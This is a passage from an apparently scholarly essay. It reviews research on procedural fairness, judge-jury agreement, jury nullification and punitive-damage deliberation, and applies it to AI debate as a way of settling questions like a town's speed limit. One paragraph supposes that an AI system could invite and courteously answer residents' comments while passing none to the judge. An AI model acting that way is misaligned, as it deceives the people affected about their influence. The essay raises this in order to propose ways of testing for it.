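| Truth | 4.62 | 5.13 |
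| Legitimacy | 4.97 | 4.98 |

The two procedures were equally acceptable overall, apparently for different reasons. Some of the large gap in perceived justice may come from restricting what the parties could say rather than from having the judge investigate. The inquisitorial version let the parties ask only minor clarifying questions, which makes it more extreme than a real continental trial, and MacCoun notes that inquisitorial procedures get better ratings when they give the parties a chance to speak.

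Sevier also found that people see some disputes as mainly about truth, such as who committed a murder, and others as mainly about justice, such as whether a driver behaved reasonably or what punishment is right. Another experiment suggested that people are more willing to accept a decision when the procedure suits the dispute. If this carries over to AI debate, the public might accept the verdict of a debate about what the speed limit should be more readily than one about how many injuries a lower limit would prevent. Researchers can check verdicts about injuries for accuracy, so the public would most readily accept debate on questions where there is least other evidence that it works.

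### Preferences in other countries

Americans may prefer adversarial procedure because they grew up with it, but German students in a 1976 study did not favour the kind of procedure used in their own courts. *Procedure*, by LaTour, Houlden and colleagues, compared 128 students in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, with 128 in Hamburg. The students considered twelve unnamed procedures for settling an assault case in which ten statements of evidence favoured one side and four favoured the other. The Americans liked adversarial procedure best and bargaining least. The Germans liked mediation with a representative for each side best, and a single investigator with an active judge least, although judges dominate German trials.

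The Germans tended to dislike any procedure in which an outsider decided, and even those playing the outsider didn't want the final say. When an outsider had to decide, though, both groups preferred the adversarial version. They agreed on using opposing advocates despite having quite different views about whether there should be a judge at all. AI debate always ends with a judge's decision, so people who would rather negotiate a speed limit among themselves may object to it however well the debaters argue.

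Lind, Huo and Tyler (1994) point out that the early comparisons covered only the United States and Western Europe. According to MacCoun, people in Asian countries tend to split their support between adversarial procedure and mediation. The reasons people give for finding a procedure fair seem to vary less between countries. In their 1997 study, Lind and colleagues found that relational concerns played a similar part among students in Germany, Hong Kong and Japan. But the effect of having a say is stronger among people who dislike aloof or arrogant authorities, an attitude that is more common in the United States and Germany than in China or Mexico.

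Thibaut and Walker's group also tried to remove self-interest from the choice of procedure, using an idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who defined fair principles as those people would choose without knowing their own advantages. Students who didn't know whether the evidence would favour them still ranked adversarial procedure first. LaTour and colleagues report that these students preferred procedures they believed would help the disadvantaged side while letting both sides be heard. The fact-buying experiment had found that adversarial procedure did tilt towards the weaker case. Someone who might end up with that case has reason to welcome the tilt as protection, but a judge who wants the right answer doesn't share that reason.

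### Acceptance and the right to decide

If a respectful hearing makes people more willing to accept a bad result, those in power can offer the hearing instead of improving the result. MacCoun describes a settlement conference at which the lawyers had agreed on terms, but one of them feared that his client would refuse because she wanted her day in court. The judge put on his robe, took her into an empty courtroom, sat her in the witness chair and listened to her story. She then agreed to the settlement. MacCoun also cites a review of 45 studies which found that fair treatment usually matters most to people who think they did badly, and these people may have the best reason to complain.

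He recognises that the same tendency makes cooperation possible in a diverse society, where interests conflict and resources are scarce. Tyler has long argued that governments can govern without coercion only if people see them as legitimate. This reply is stronger on contested values, where no result will satisfy everyone and nobody can prove the losers wrong. If residents who wanted to keep the old speed limit obey the new one because the town listened to them, their cooperation has some value even if the new limit is a mistake. The woman in the witness chair may also have got what she most wanted. I think the judge wronged her only if he let her believe that her story could change the terms.

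People may be less likely to accept a decision when their moral convictions are involved. MacCoun describes work by Skitka in which deeply held moral beliefs predicted people's acceptance of threatening court or legislative decisions better than their views of the procedure did. People who accept a decision may still not obey it. Among Californians who had dealt with the police or courts, trust in the authorities predicted acceptance fairly well (a coefficient of 0.46), as did fair treatment (0.32), but both predicted compliance only weakly (0.12 and 0.06).

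Most of these studies measured how fair or satisfying people found a procedure, or whether they accepted its result. Sevier also measured perceived legitimacy, which is people's belief that an authority is entitled to decide. He asked, for example, how willing people were to respect and abide by a court's decisions. Normative legitimacy is actually being entitled to decide, which surveys alone can't establish. Tyler has said that his model "does not address normative issues" about whether people ought to defer. A town council can have the right to set a speed limit even if half the town thinks it behaved badly. A company that ran an AI debate on the limit would not acquire that right just because residents thought the debate was fair, though they could vote to give it the power.

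### When both advocates are machines

The advocates in these experiments were people, so the results apply to AI debate only by analogy. An AI debater argues for an answer and has no client. A resident who wants a lower speed limit hasn't chosen the debater on that side and can't instruct it, and it may drop the argument she cares about most for one more likely to win. Her position is closer to that of LaTour's observers than his defendants. Observers were satisfied with a second attorney, but defendants needed one they had chosen themselves. An AI debate could therefore look fair to an audience while the people affected by the result feel that nobody spoke for them.

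If people accept verdicts because the procedure gives them control, the town could let residents choose a debater, brief it and reject arguments made in their name. This might not be enough if people accept verdicts because they feel respected. Being heard shows people they have standing in a group partly because someone with authority there has taken the trouble to listen, and MacCoun cites evidence that fair treatment has more effect when the authority belongs to one's own group. Attention from a machine may not mean the same thing. A human official who had to answer residents' arguments might do more for them than a better debater.

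AI systems could also make it very easy to hold hearings that have no effect on the verdict. A system could invite comments from every resident, reply courteously to each and pass none of them to the judge. Going by the students who spoke after their target was final, many residents would probably consider this fairer than not being asked. MacCoun suggests comparing what people believe about a procedure with what it does, and AI debate makes this comparison unusually easy. Researchers could run the same debate many times with and without a resident's comment, see how often the verdict changed, and ask the resident how much difference she thought her comment had made.

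## How often judges and juries agree, and the part played by moral sentiment

People can accept a verdict as fair even when it is wrong, so their acceptance doesn't show whether non-experts decide as trained people would. Criminal jury trials allow that comparison in real cases, because a professional judge hears the same witnesses and lawyers as the jurors. Criminal juries mostly decide questions of fact, but they must also judge how much doubt is reasonable, and many people suspect them of acquitting defendants they like or ignoring laws they dislike.

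### The verdicts judges would have given

In the 1950s the lawyer Harry Kalven and the social scientist Hans Zeisel sent questionnaires to trial judges across the United States. For each recent jury trial they described, the judges gave the jury's verdict and the verdict they would have reached alone. Kalven and Zeisel published the answers, from 555 judges about 3,576 criminal trials, in *The American Jury* (1966).

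*Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, 2005) repeated the comparison with 318 felony trials held in 2000 and 2001 in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, DC. This time the judges recorded their own verdict before the jury announced its decision. Lawyers and more than 3,600 jurors also filled in questionnaires, whereas Kalven and Zeisel had only the judges' reports about the jurors.

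| Judge would have | Jury | 1950s (% of trials) | 2000–01 (% of trials) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convicted | Convicted | 62.0 | 58.5 |
| Convicted | Acquitted | 16.9 | 16.0 |
| Convicted | Could not agree | 4.4 | 6.9 |
| Acquitted | Acquitted | 13.4 | 11.6 |
| Acquitted | Convicted | 2.2 | 5.0 |
| Acquitted | Could not agree | 1.1 | 1.9 |

The best-known figure from *The American Jury*, 78 per cent agreement between judge and jury, depends on how one counts hung juries, which could not reach a verdict. Kalven and Zeisel counted half of them as convictions and half as acquittals. Hans, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues report in *The Hung Jury* that Kalven and Zeisel based this split on one experienced prosecutor's estimate of how such cases eventually turned out. Agreement is 75 per cent if every hung jury counts as a disagreement and 80 per cent if hung juries are left out. For the later trials,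 agreement is about 75 per cent with hung juries split evenly, 70 per cent with them counted as disagreements and 77 per cent with them left out.

When judge and jury disagreed, the jury was usually the more lenient. In the 1950s, juries acquitted against the judge's view nearly eight times as often as they convicted against it. By 2000 the ratio had fallen to about three to one. The rate of agreement also varied widely by place, from 64 per cent of trials in Washington and 66 per cent in the Bronx to 88 per cent in Los Angeles and 89 per cent in Phoenix. In Phoenix the juries were slightly harsher than the judges, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

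These figures compare lay jurors with trained judges who heard the same lawyers. They don't show whether the lawyers helped either group, because nobody recorded what the jurors or judges would have decided without them. For AI debate, the figures are evidence about whether a non-expert judge would reach the same verdict as an expert who read the same transcript. The judges' verdicts were also hypothetical, and a judge may be more careful when the verdict could send someone to prison.

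### Why they disagree

Judges and jurors in the later study rated the evidence against the defendant from 1 (weak) to 7 (strong). When judges gave it a 4, they would have convicted about 65 per cent of the time, while juries convicted in about half of the same cases. At 5, the rates were over 90 per cent for judges and nearly 80 per cent for juries. Eisenberg and colleagues concluded that judges need less evidence to convict. The difference remained when they used the jurors' ratings instead of the judges' and when they controlled for the type of charge, the court and the make-up of the jury.

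The threshold can't be the whole explanation, though. Of the acquittals that the judge would not have given, 15 were in cases that judges rated as strong, but only two were in cases that jurors rated as strong. So when a jury acquitted in what the judge considered a strong case, the jurors had usually found the evidence weaker than the judge had. Eisenberg and colleagues also mention a 1971 survey in which judges said that proof beyond reasonable doubt meant a probability of 89 per cent, while jurors said 79 per cent. If jurors applied the standard they described, they would convict more readily than judges.

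Group discussion may explain some of the juries' leniency. A judge decides alone, but jurors have to persuade one another, and those arguing for acquittal need only raise a doubt. Hans and colleagues describe a review of mock-jury experiments in which a two-thirds majority for acquittal prevailed 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for a two-thirds majority for conviction. Real juries show a weaker tendency towards acquittal. Of 89 juries with a strong majority for conviction on the first vote, 11 went on to acquit, while only 3 of 71 with a strong majority for acquittal went on to convict.

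The complexity of the evidence made little clear difference to how often judge and jury agreed. They agreed in 76 per cent of cases where the judge considered the evidence simple, 81 per cent where it was moderately complex and 54 per cent where it was highly complex, though there were only 13 cases in the last group. Complicated law made little difference either. This is mildly encouraging for the use of non-expert judges in AI debate, but an ordinary felony trial is much easier to follow than many of the questions people hope to settle that way. Professionals may also be poor at noticing when laypeople are struggling. Hans and colleagues found that the judge rated the case as less complex than the jurors did in three-quarters of trials. They also found that juries that hung on at least one charge had more difficulty understanding their cases than other juries did.

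Studies comparing expert and non-expert judges of AI debates could use the rating scale. If two judges choose different winners, their ratings of how strong the arguments were would help show whether they read the debate differently or wanted different amounts of proof.

### Do close cases free jurors to follow their values?

Kalven and Zeisel thought moral sentiment explained much of the disagreement between judges and juries. *Liberation Reconsidered* (Farrell and Givelber, 2010) reports that Kalven and Zeisel attributed 54 per cent of it to differing views of the evidence and 40 per cent to jurors' feelings about the defendant or the law. They attributed the rest to lawyers of unequal skill and to facts that only the judge knew.

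They also thought that evidence and sentiment worked together, an idea now called the liberation hypothesis. When the evidence is close, jurors can follow their sympathies without feeling that they are defying the facts. Suppose a man is on trial for hitting someone who had been harassing his sister, and the witnesses disagree about who struck first. Jurors who sympathise with him may settle the doubt in his favour. If a camera had filmed him striking first, the same sympathy probably wouldn't get him acquitted.

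However, the evidence for this came from judges' explanations of why juries had disagreed with them, and judges may not know the juries' reasons. In the later study, judges correctly predicted the jury's verdict in 81 per cent of cases, but only 69 per cent of their predictions of acquittal were right.

Farrell and Givelber tested the hypothesis on 289 of the later trials, using jurors' ratings averaged within each jury. The jurors had rated how fair they thought the law and the legally correct outcome were, how much sympathy they felt for the defendant, and how much they worried about what a conviction would do to him. If the hypothesis is right, these feelings should matter most when the jurors themselves think the evidence is close.

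The results mostly went against the theory. Juries that acquitted when the judge would have convicted did think the law less fair, rating its unfairness at 2.80 out of 7 on average, compared with 2.22 when both favoured conviction. But these ratings no longer significantly predicted such acquittals once Farrell and Givelber controlled for how close the jurors thought the case was. In cases that jurors considered close, neither their view of the law nor their feelings about the defendant predicted an acquittal against the judge's view. Jurors' views of the law did predict these acquittals in cases that the judge considered close, which may be why the theory seemed right to judges.

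Jurors felt more sympathy for defendants they convicted than for those they acquitted, the opposite of what we would expect if sympathy led to acquittals. Farrell and Givelber suggest that jurors who have just acquitted someone have no reason to worry about what will happen to him. This seems likely, and it shows a weakness in the test. The jurors answered after the verdict, so their sympathy may have affected the verdict and then faded because of it.

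A clean criminal record was the best predictor that a jury would acquit a defendant the judge would have convicted. This happened to 30 per cent of defendants without a record and 13.5 per cent of those with one. Farrell and Givelber count a clean record as evidence, and conclude that judges and juries weigh the same evidence differently. But a clean record also makes people sympathetic. They cite a reanalysis of Kalven and Zeisel's data in which judges were much more likely to say that the jury had sympathised with a defendant if he had no record. A juror who thinks "he has never been in trouble before" may not know whether they are judging the defendant less likely to have committed the crime or deciding that he deserves another chance.

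I would therefore treat the liberation hypothesis as unsupported rather than refuted. The study gives no good reason to think that non-experts fall back on their feelings whenever the arguments are balanced, but it relies on jurors being able to report what influenced them.

### Agreement is not accuracy

Judges and juries would often agree by chance, which makes an agreement rate of 77 per cent less impressive. Leaving out hung juries, judges in the later study would have convicted about 82 per cent of defendants, and juries convicted about 70 per cent. If each had ignored the evidence and decided at random at those rates, both would have convicted in about 57 per cent of cases and both would have acquitted in about 5 per cent, so they would have agreed about 62 per cent of the time.

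Judges and juries can also agree because they make the same mistakes. Suppose that in 100 trials the judge and jury both convict 65 defendants and both acquit 15, so they agree 80 times. Of the 20 disagreements, the judge is right in 12 and the jury in 8. If every shared verdict is correct, the judge is right 92 times and the jury 88. Now suppose that ten of the 65 were innocent, and that in each of their trials a confident but mistaken eyewitness convinced both judge and jury. The judge is then right 82 times and the jury 78, even though their verdicts are the same as before.

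A higher agreement rate doesn't necessarily mean better juries, either. Kim, Park and colleagues (2013) found in *Judge‐Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* that judges and juries agreed 91.4 per cent of the time in the first three years of South Korea's jury system. But Korean juries and judges can influence each other. The Supreme Court of Korea (2024) explains that jurors who can't reach a unanimous verdict must hear the judge's assessment of the evidence before trying again, and that the judge doesn't have to follow their verdict. Some of the agreement may therefore come from jurors deferring to the judge, or from judges choosing not to overrule the jury.

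In *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts* (2006), the statistician Bruce Spencer uses how often judges and juries agree to estimate how often they are right. He starts by assuming that judge and jury are equally accurate and that their errors are unrelated. If each is right with probability *p*, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is *p*² + (1 − *p*)². An agreement rate of 0.77 gives a *p* of about 0.87. The equation also has a second solution, 0.13, in which both are usually wrong, but Spencer takes the higher value.

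He argues that 87 per cent probably overstates the jury's accuracy, because the true figure is lower if judges are more accurate than juries or if the two tend to make the same mistakes. The corresponding figure for Kalven and Zeisel's trials is 89 per cent.

Spencer's fuller model also uses the ratings of the evidence. It treats the defendant's real guilt or innocence as a hidden variable and estimates how closely the verdicts and ratings follow it. *On Measuring the Balance between Wrongful Convictions and Wrongful Acquittals* (Spencer, 2007) gives these estimates per 100 trials.

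| | Jury | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 83 | 88 |
| Innocent defendants convicted | 7.1 | 10.5 |
| Guilty defendants acquitted | 9.8 | 1.3 |

The estimates are fragile. The judge's lead of five correct verdicts has a standard error of five, so there may be no real difference. Removing five cases in which jurors called the evidence weak but convicted anyway cut the estimated chance of a jury convicting an innocent defendant from 25 to 17 per cent. The model also assumes that judge and jury err independently once their ratings and the defendant's true guilt are taken into account. Spencer acknowledges that strong but misleading evidence, such as the mistaken eyewitness's testimony, would violate this assumption. The four courts were not a random sample, so he warns against applying the numbers elsewhere.

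It is also unclear what the hidden variable represents. A "correct" verdict could mean that the defendant committed the crime, or that the prosecution proved it to the legal standard, and Spencer thinks the model probably captures a mixture of the two. One could run the same calculation on verdicts from AI debates about values, with a panel of ethicists in place of the judge and non-experts in place of the jury. The hidden variable would then be whatever makes the two groups tend to agree, which might be moral truth or might equally be an assumption they all grew up with.

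### Error or moral information

If the judge's verdict is the standard, a lenient jury is making mistakes. By Spencer's estimates, the juries did get more verdicts wrong than the judges, but they made fewer of the mistakes that the law considers worse. Per 100 trials, they convicted 3.4 fewer innocent people and acquitted 8.5 more guilty ones. On these numbers, the juries did better if convicting an innocent person is more than two and a half times as bad as acquitting a guilty one. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone put the ratio at ten. If a wrongful acquittal counts as one point and a wrongful conviction as ten, the juries' errors total 81 points and the judges' 106.

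Two judges of an AI debate could interpret the arguments the same way and still reach different verdicts because one is more afraid of a particular mistake. A simple accuracy score does not show this. Researchers who count every departure from the expert's verdict as an error assume that the expert weighed the possible mistakes correctly.

The other view of leniency is that jurors know something about fairness that the law leaves out. The US Supreme Court took this view in *Duncan v. Louisiana* (1968), which guaranteed jury trials in serious state criminal cases. Farrell and Givelber recount that the court thought a defendant might reasonably prefer a jury's common sense to the "more tutored but perhaps less sympathetic reaction of the single judge". The court cited Kalven and Zeisel as evidence that juries that disagree with the judge are usually serving the purpose juries exist for.

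The clearest example is jury nullification, in which jurors acquit someone they believe to be guilty because they think the law, or its use in that case, is unjust. Before the American Civil War, northern juries often acquitted people who had helped runaway slaves. During Prohibition, juries often did the same for people charged with alcohol offences. Most people would now say that the juries who protected fugitives recognised a wrong in the law. But in 1955, while Kalven and Zeisel were collecting their data, an all-white jury in Mississippi acquitted two white men of murdering Emmett Till, a Black 14-year-old, and the men admitted to the killing in a magazine a few months later. That verdict also expressed the jurors' values, so we need more than a jury's departure from the law to judge whether its values are better than the law's.

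Critics can also object that nullification is undemocratic, because it lets a few citizens set aside, in one case, a law that an elected legislature passed. Defenders can reply that legislators write general rules and can't foresee every case, so a jury that makes an exception need not be rejecting the rule. This reply is stronger when a jury spares one sympathetic defendant than when juries routinely refuse to convict under a particular law.

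Outright nullification seems to be rare. Using the same four-court data, Hannaford-Agor and Hans (2003) concluded in *Nullification at Work* that it is an unlikely factor in the vast majority of felony trials. They found that jurors mostly thought the law and the outcome were fair, but that doubts about the law's fairness predicted hung juries. When such doubts did affect verdicts, they thought, it was probably by changing how jurors saw the evidence rather than by leading them to deliberately disregard the law.

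If that is right, values can affect a verdict even when everyone believes they are discussing facts. After a debate about the speed limit, a judge who takes the bus might sincerely doubt the forecast of fewer injuries and never mention the longer journey. Researchers could test this by showing two groups the same forecast and the same criticisms, and telling only one group that the speed limit depends on the answer. If bus passengers who are told this trust the forecast less than those who aren't, their interests are affecting how they read the evidence.

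## Punitive damages and the severity shift in mock juries

In a criminal trial, values seem to affect the verdict mostly through how jurors interpret the evidence. Values play a much more open role when an American civil jury sets punitive damages, which a wrongdoer pays on top of compensation as punishment and to deter others. By then the jurors have decided what the defendant did. No further fact about what happened would show that $1 million is the right punishment and $2 million the wrong one, so choosing the amount is close to a pure value judgment.

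From about 1995, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the law professor Cass Sunstein and the management professor David Schkade ran experiments on how people make this choice. They recorded what jurors thought before any discussion, which courts don't do, so they could measure what the discussion changed.

### Shared outrage, erratic dollars

For *Assessing Punitive Damages* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 1997), 899 people eligible for jury service judged a set of personal injury cases. Some rated how outrageous the defendant's behaviour was and others rated how severely to punish the defendant, both on a scale from 0 to 6. A third group set punitive damages in dollars. The participants didn't meet. Instead, a computer drew random groups of twelve, called statistical juries, and took the median of each group's answers as its verdict.

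On the two rating scales, one statistical jury's verdict predicted another's well. Juries made up entirely of rich people, poor people, men, women, or Black or white people ranked the cases in much the same way. Sunstein and colleagues caution that the cases all concerned product liability, so people might agree less about, say, sexual harassment. They also note that people agreed more on the order of the cases than on the exact scores.

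The agreement disappeared when people had to name a sum. In *The outrage heuristic*, Sunstein (2024) gives the example of a group that scores a defendant's conduct as a four and might then award $500,000, $2 million or $10 million. The awards varied so much that the researchers could not connect the differences to race, age, sex or education.

They explain these results with an outrage model. Bad conduct outrages people, their outrage largely determines how severely they want to punish, and they then have to turn that wish into a dollar amount. The last step causes the trouble because the dollar scale starts at zero and has no upper limit. Psychologists call this scaling without a modulus (a reference point that gives the numbers meaning). Two jurors may be equally angry with a boat builder, but one considers $1 million a heavy penalty for a company and the other $20 million.

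The same thing happens when people rate the loudness of sounds on an open-ended scale. In *Are Juries Less Erratic than Individuals?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman quote a participant in such an experiment: "with no standard I could just place the tone where it seemed to belong." Ratings vary much less once the experimenter supplies a standard.

*Shared outrage and erratic awards* (Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein, 1998) found that the harm to the victim and the size of the firm, as well as outrage, had a pronounced effect on awards. But people ignored how likely the wrongdoer was to be caught, which many economists consider essential. Suppose a firm causes $100,000 of harm to each victim and only half the victims sue. If each one who sues receives $200,000, half of it as punishment, the firm pays for all the harm it does. Sunstein reports that changing the stated probability of detection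 made no difference to people's awards, even when the experimenters drew attention to it. Most people also rejected the idea of lowering penalties when detection was likely. An economist may call this a mistake, but someone who thinks a punishment should match the wrong would not, so how well these jurors agree with experts depends on which experts are asked.

### What discussion did to the verdicts

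Real jurors talk before they decide, and discussion might have brought the dollar figures closer together. *Deliberating about Dollars* (Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman, 2000) tested this using 15 injury cases and 3,048 jury-eligible citizens of Phoenix, Arizona, in 509 juries of six. The jurors first recorded their judgments privately. Each jury then had to reach a unanimous verdict, both in dollars and on a scale from 0 (no punishment) to 8 (extremely severe punishment).

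Discussion raised the dollar awards. Of the verdicts that awarded any money, 83 per cent were higher than the median of the jurors' private judgments. In 27 per cent of cases, the verdict was at least as high as the highest figure any juror had started with. Schkade and colleagues call this increase the severity shift.

The deliberation shift is the percentage of jurors who started below the verdict minus the percentage who started above it. It is based on numbers of jurors rather than dollars because a few enormous verdicts would dominate any average. In one example, six jurors privately favoured sums ranging from $0 to $5 million and then agreed on $750,000. Four had started lower and two higher, so the shift was two jurors out of six, or about 33 per cent. A verdict at the median would give a shift of zero. Sunstein describes another jury whose members started at $200,000, $300,000, $2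 million and, in three cases, $10 million. Their median was $6 million, but they agreed on $15 million. All six had started below that, so the shift was 100 per cent.

Juries usually settled on a higher rating than their median juror's when that rating was 4 or more, and on a lower one when it was below 4. In one case, a man nearly drowned on a badly built yacht. Individual jurors were angry about this, and juries were angrier. The median sum rose from $450,000 for individual jurors to $1 million for juries. In another case, a shopper fell when an escalator stopped suddenly. Most jurors saw this as an accident, and discussion made them more lenient on the rating scale. The size of the shift did not depend on how widely a jury's members disagreed at the start.

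Discussion also made dollar verdicts less predictable. For a case with a predicted award of $2 million, Schkade and colleagues compared the range of verdicts expected from juries that deliberated with the range expected from statistical juries.

| | Low end | High end | High end divided by low end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberating juries | $0.30 million | $15.48 million | about 52 |
| Statistical juries | $0.69 million | $8.22 million | about 12 |

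Schkade and colleagues found that discussion raised high awards the most, which spreads awards further apart than an equal percentage rise in all of them would. Suppose three juries hearing the same case have medians of $500,000, $2 million and $8 million before discussion. The highest is 16 times the lowest, and it still would be if discussion doubled every figure. But if discussion raises the lowest by a fifth, to $600,000, and triples the highest, to $24 million, the highest becomes 40 times the lowest. Judged by consistency between independent panels, these juries would have done better to use the median of their members' initial figures without discussion.

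### Polarization and rhetorical asymmetry

The movement in the ratings is an example of group polarization, in which groups tend to move further in the direction their members already leaned once they have discussed an issue. Schkade and colleagues give the example of people who moderately favour gun control and favour it more strongly after talking to one another.

One proposed cause of the severity shift is the supply of arguments. If five of six jurors think the yacht builder behaved badly, most of the points anyone raises will be against the builder, and each juror will hear some that are new. The other is social influence. People notice where the group stands and adjust their own position, and learning what others think has a similar effect even when nobody gives a reason. Both can operate even when the group is wrong. Polarization isn't inevitable, however, since the moderated groups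 in deliberative polls often haven't polarized.

Polarization alone can't explain the dollar verdicts, because it should have made small awards smaller, and they rose too. Schkade and colleagues therefore proposed a rhetorical asymmetry, in which arguments in one direction are more persuasive whatever the merits of the case. Once a jury has agreed that a company deserves punishment, a juror who wants a larger sum can say that a small one won't get the company's attention. It is harder to think of an equally good general reason for a smaller sum. In a separate test, 87 law students found it easier to argue for higher awards than for lower ones. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because arguments that law students find easy to make may not persuade jurors.

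The explanation also depends on what happened to small awards, and the researchers changed their account of that. *Are Juries Less Erratic than Individuals?*, the earlier draft, reported that discussion reduced small awards and described the dollar results as ordinary polarization. It also put the share of verdicts at or above the highest juror's figure at 21 per cent. The published version is more likely to be right, but given the change, the asymmetry should be treated as less certain than the rise in large awards.

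In criminal trials, by contrast, discussion may favour the defendant. In mock juries, jurors who want to acquit have an advantage over an equally large group who want to convict, a pattern called the leniency asymmetry. Robert MacCoun and Norbert Kerr reviewed the early experiments on it in 1988. *Explaining Jury Verdicts* (Devine, Olafson and colleagues, 2004) reports that laboratory juries that start without a two-thirds majority for either verdict generally acquit or hang.

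Evidence from real trials is less clear. A handful of later field studies found either no advantage for acquittal or an advantage for conviction. Kerr and MacCoun (2012), in *Is the Leniency Asymmetry Really Dead?*, point to a possible bias in how the researchers in those studies coded their data.

If the laboratory results are right, discussion doesn't inherently make jurors harsher or more lenient. The rules for reaching a decision probably matter more, since jurors who want a low punitive award have no standard like reasonable doubt to appeal to.

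An AI debate could have the same problem even with perfectly matched debaters, because the wording of the question may make one side easier to argue. A judge asked "Should the town lower its speed limit?" may keep the present limit unless the case for change is strong. Asking "Which limit should the town have?" avoids making the present limit the default. Researchers could run the same debaters on both versions and see whether the winner changes. A persistent advantage for one side would be harder to interpret. If the debater who wants a lower limit usually wins because injuries are more vivid than delays, people will disagree about whether that is a rhetorical asymmetry or whether injuries really are the better reason.

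### Whether the shift is an error

Schkade and colleagues did not say that discussion had made the verdicts worse. They wrote that without an independent theory of how large the awards should be, the evidence doesn't rule out the hopeful view that the increase is a benefit of talking things through, though it doesn't support that view either.

The caution is justified for the severity shift. Jurors who privately chose $450,000 for the yacht case may have thought about it for a few minutes, then learned from one another why the builder's conduct was worse than they had realised. If so, the $1 million they reached after deliberating was the more considered judgment. The median of their first impressions is a useful baseline for measuring change, but that doesn't make it the correct answer.

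The wider spread is harder to defend. When one jury awards $300,000 and another $15 million on the same facts, at least one of them is probably far from the right amount. Even if there is no single right amount, only a range of reasonable ones, a defendant before the second jury pays fifty times as much because of which six people were on it, and that is relevant under few theories of punishment.

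### Exxon's money

The oil company Exxon helped pay for this research. It was fighting a very large punitive award over the 1989 oil spill from its tanker *Exxon Valdez* in Alaska's Prince William Sound. According to Sheldon Krimsky, who wrote about the funding of science, the company looked for academics who would publish articles showing that juries were not competent to award punitive damages. In their papers, Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade thanked Exxon for its support and said it was not responsible for their analysis or conclusions.

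The award had come down to $2.5 billion by the time the U.S. Supreme Court heard *Exxon Shipping Co. v. Baker* (2008). The court thought the real problem with punitive damages was their "stark unpredictability". In a large collection of state trials, the median jury had awarded punitive damages of 0.62 times the compensation, but the mean was 2.90 times and the standard deviation was 13.81, so a few awards were enormous relative to the harm. The court also mentioned two Alabama cases with strikingly similar facts and similar compensation, in which one jury awarded $4 million in punitive damages and the other awarded none.

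In footnote 17 the court listed the mock-jury studies and declined to rely on them because Exxon had partly funded them. It then limited punitive damages in maritime cases like this one to the amount of compensatory damages, which reduced the award to $507.5 million. The ABA Journal's *Footnote 17 in Exxon Decision Gets Dissed and Dissected* reports critics' complaint that the court had adopted the approach of the studies it said it was ignoring. The complaint has some merit. The court assumed that the median award across hundreds of trials, unlike the unpredictable outliers, expressed a reasonable sense of punishment, and the researchers had likewise measured how far individual juries departed from a median.

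Epstein and Clarke (2010), in *Academic Integrity and Legal Scholarship in the Wake of Exxon Shipping*, argue that courts should judge research by its reliability, validity and transparency, and not only by who paid for it. This seems fair, because a funder's interest can't make a result false, but it can affect which questions researchers ask. A company facing a huge award has good reason to pay for studies of whether juries are erratic, and much less reason to pay for studies of what they do well, so it makes sense to look for independent evidence.

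### Real trials and mock ones

The legal scholar Neil Vidmar argued in *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform* (2004) that serious problems of method limited what judges and legislators could learn from the simulations about real juries. Real trials do differ greatly from the simulations. The *Exxon Valdez* trial had several phases and involved a class of 32,000 people, and the jurors knew that their verdict would cost a company real money. Mock jurors decide from a prepared scenario and nobody pays, so they may choose more freely. A long trial may also give real jurors reference points that a scenario doesn't.

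Punitive awards in real trials look more orderly than those in mock-jury studies. *Judges, Juries, and Punitive Damages* (Eisenberg, Hannaford and colleagues, 2006) examined 11,610 American civil trials that plaintiffs had won. Judges and juries awarded punitive damages in fewer than 5 per cent of them. About 60 per cent of those awards were below $100,000, and fewer than 11 per cent exceeded $1 million.

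In the 539 cases with both compensatory and punitive damages, the size of the compensatory award was a good predictor of the punitive one, accounting for half the variation in juries' punitive awards and 81 per cent of the variation in judges'. Eisenberg and colleagues measured both kinds of award on a logarithmic scale, where the step from $10,000 to $100,000 counts as much as the step from $100,000 to $1 million. The line they fitted to the jury trials predicts punitive damages of about $9,500 for compensation of $10,000, about $61,000 for $100,000, and about $390,000 for $1 million.

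The Supreme Court had taken its alarming ratios from this article. Eisenberg, Heise and Wells, who had co-written it, objected in *Variability in Punitive Damages* (2010) that the ratio looked high and variable only because the compensatory award had not been accounted for. Their fitted line shows part of the problem, since the predicted punitive award falls from 95 per cent of the compensatory award in the smallest of the three cases to 39 per cent in the largest. A ratio that would be unusual in one case may therefore be normal in another.

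Sunstein and colleagues had already replied to an earlier analysis of this kind. They accepted that the logarithms of real awards are fairly predictable, but pointed out that the parties "live in a world of dollars, not of log dollars." Suppose each jury awards between one-fifth and five times the predicted sum. Across cases with compensation ranging from $1,000 to $10 million, larger losses will still clearly tend to bring larger punishments. But a company with a predicted award of $2 million might pay anywhere from $400,000 to $10 million.

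The two groups also asked different questions, so both sets of results can be correct. Eisenberg and colleagues asked whether the features of a case predict its award, while the mock-jury researchers asked whether one jury's verdict predicts another's in the same case. Only an experiment can answer the second question directly, because courts don't normally try a case before several juries at once. Researchers also can't use real court records to measure the severity shift, since the records don't include what each juror would have awarded before the discussion.

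Replacing jurors with professionals might not solve the problem. Judges' ratios in the real trials varied less than juries', with the judges' standard deviation at 4.54, but Eisenberg and colleagues warn that judges and juries hear different kinds of cases. The Supreme Court noted that even experienced federal judges gave widely different sentences to similar offenders before they had detailed guidelines. It concluded that verbal instructions to be proportionate were unlikely to prevent extreme awards, and that numerical limits would work better.

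### Asking for a ranking or an amount

Sunstein and colleagues suggested that courts ask juries only for judgments they make consistently. A jury could place its case among a set of standard examples, or rate it on a scale with a fixed top. Officials would then convert the answer into dollars, using a formula based on a survey of the whole population. If the public can't sensibly put a price on wrongdoing, judges or administrators could choose the sums instead.

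The same distinction applies to the judge of an AI debate. Asking how many minutes of bus delay are worth accepting to prevent one serious injury is like asking jurors to set punitive damages, because the scale has no top and most people have no reference point. Two judges who care equally about safety might answer 500 and 50,000. They would probably find it easier to say whether the town's main road is more or less dangerous than five other roads whose limits they already know and accept. With several judges, researchers could also collect the answers privately and take the median before anyone talks.

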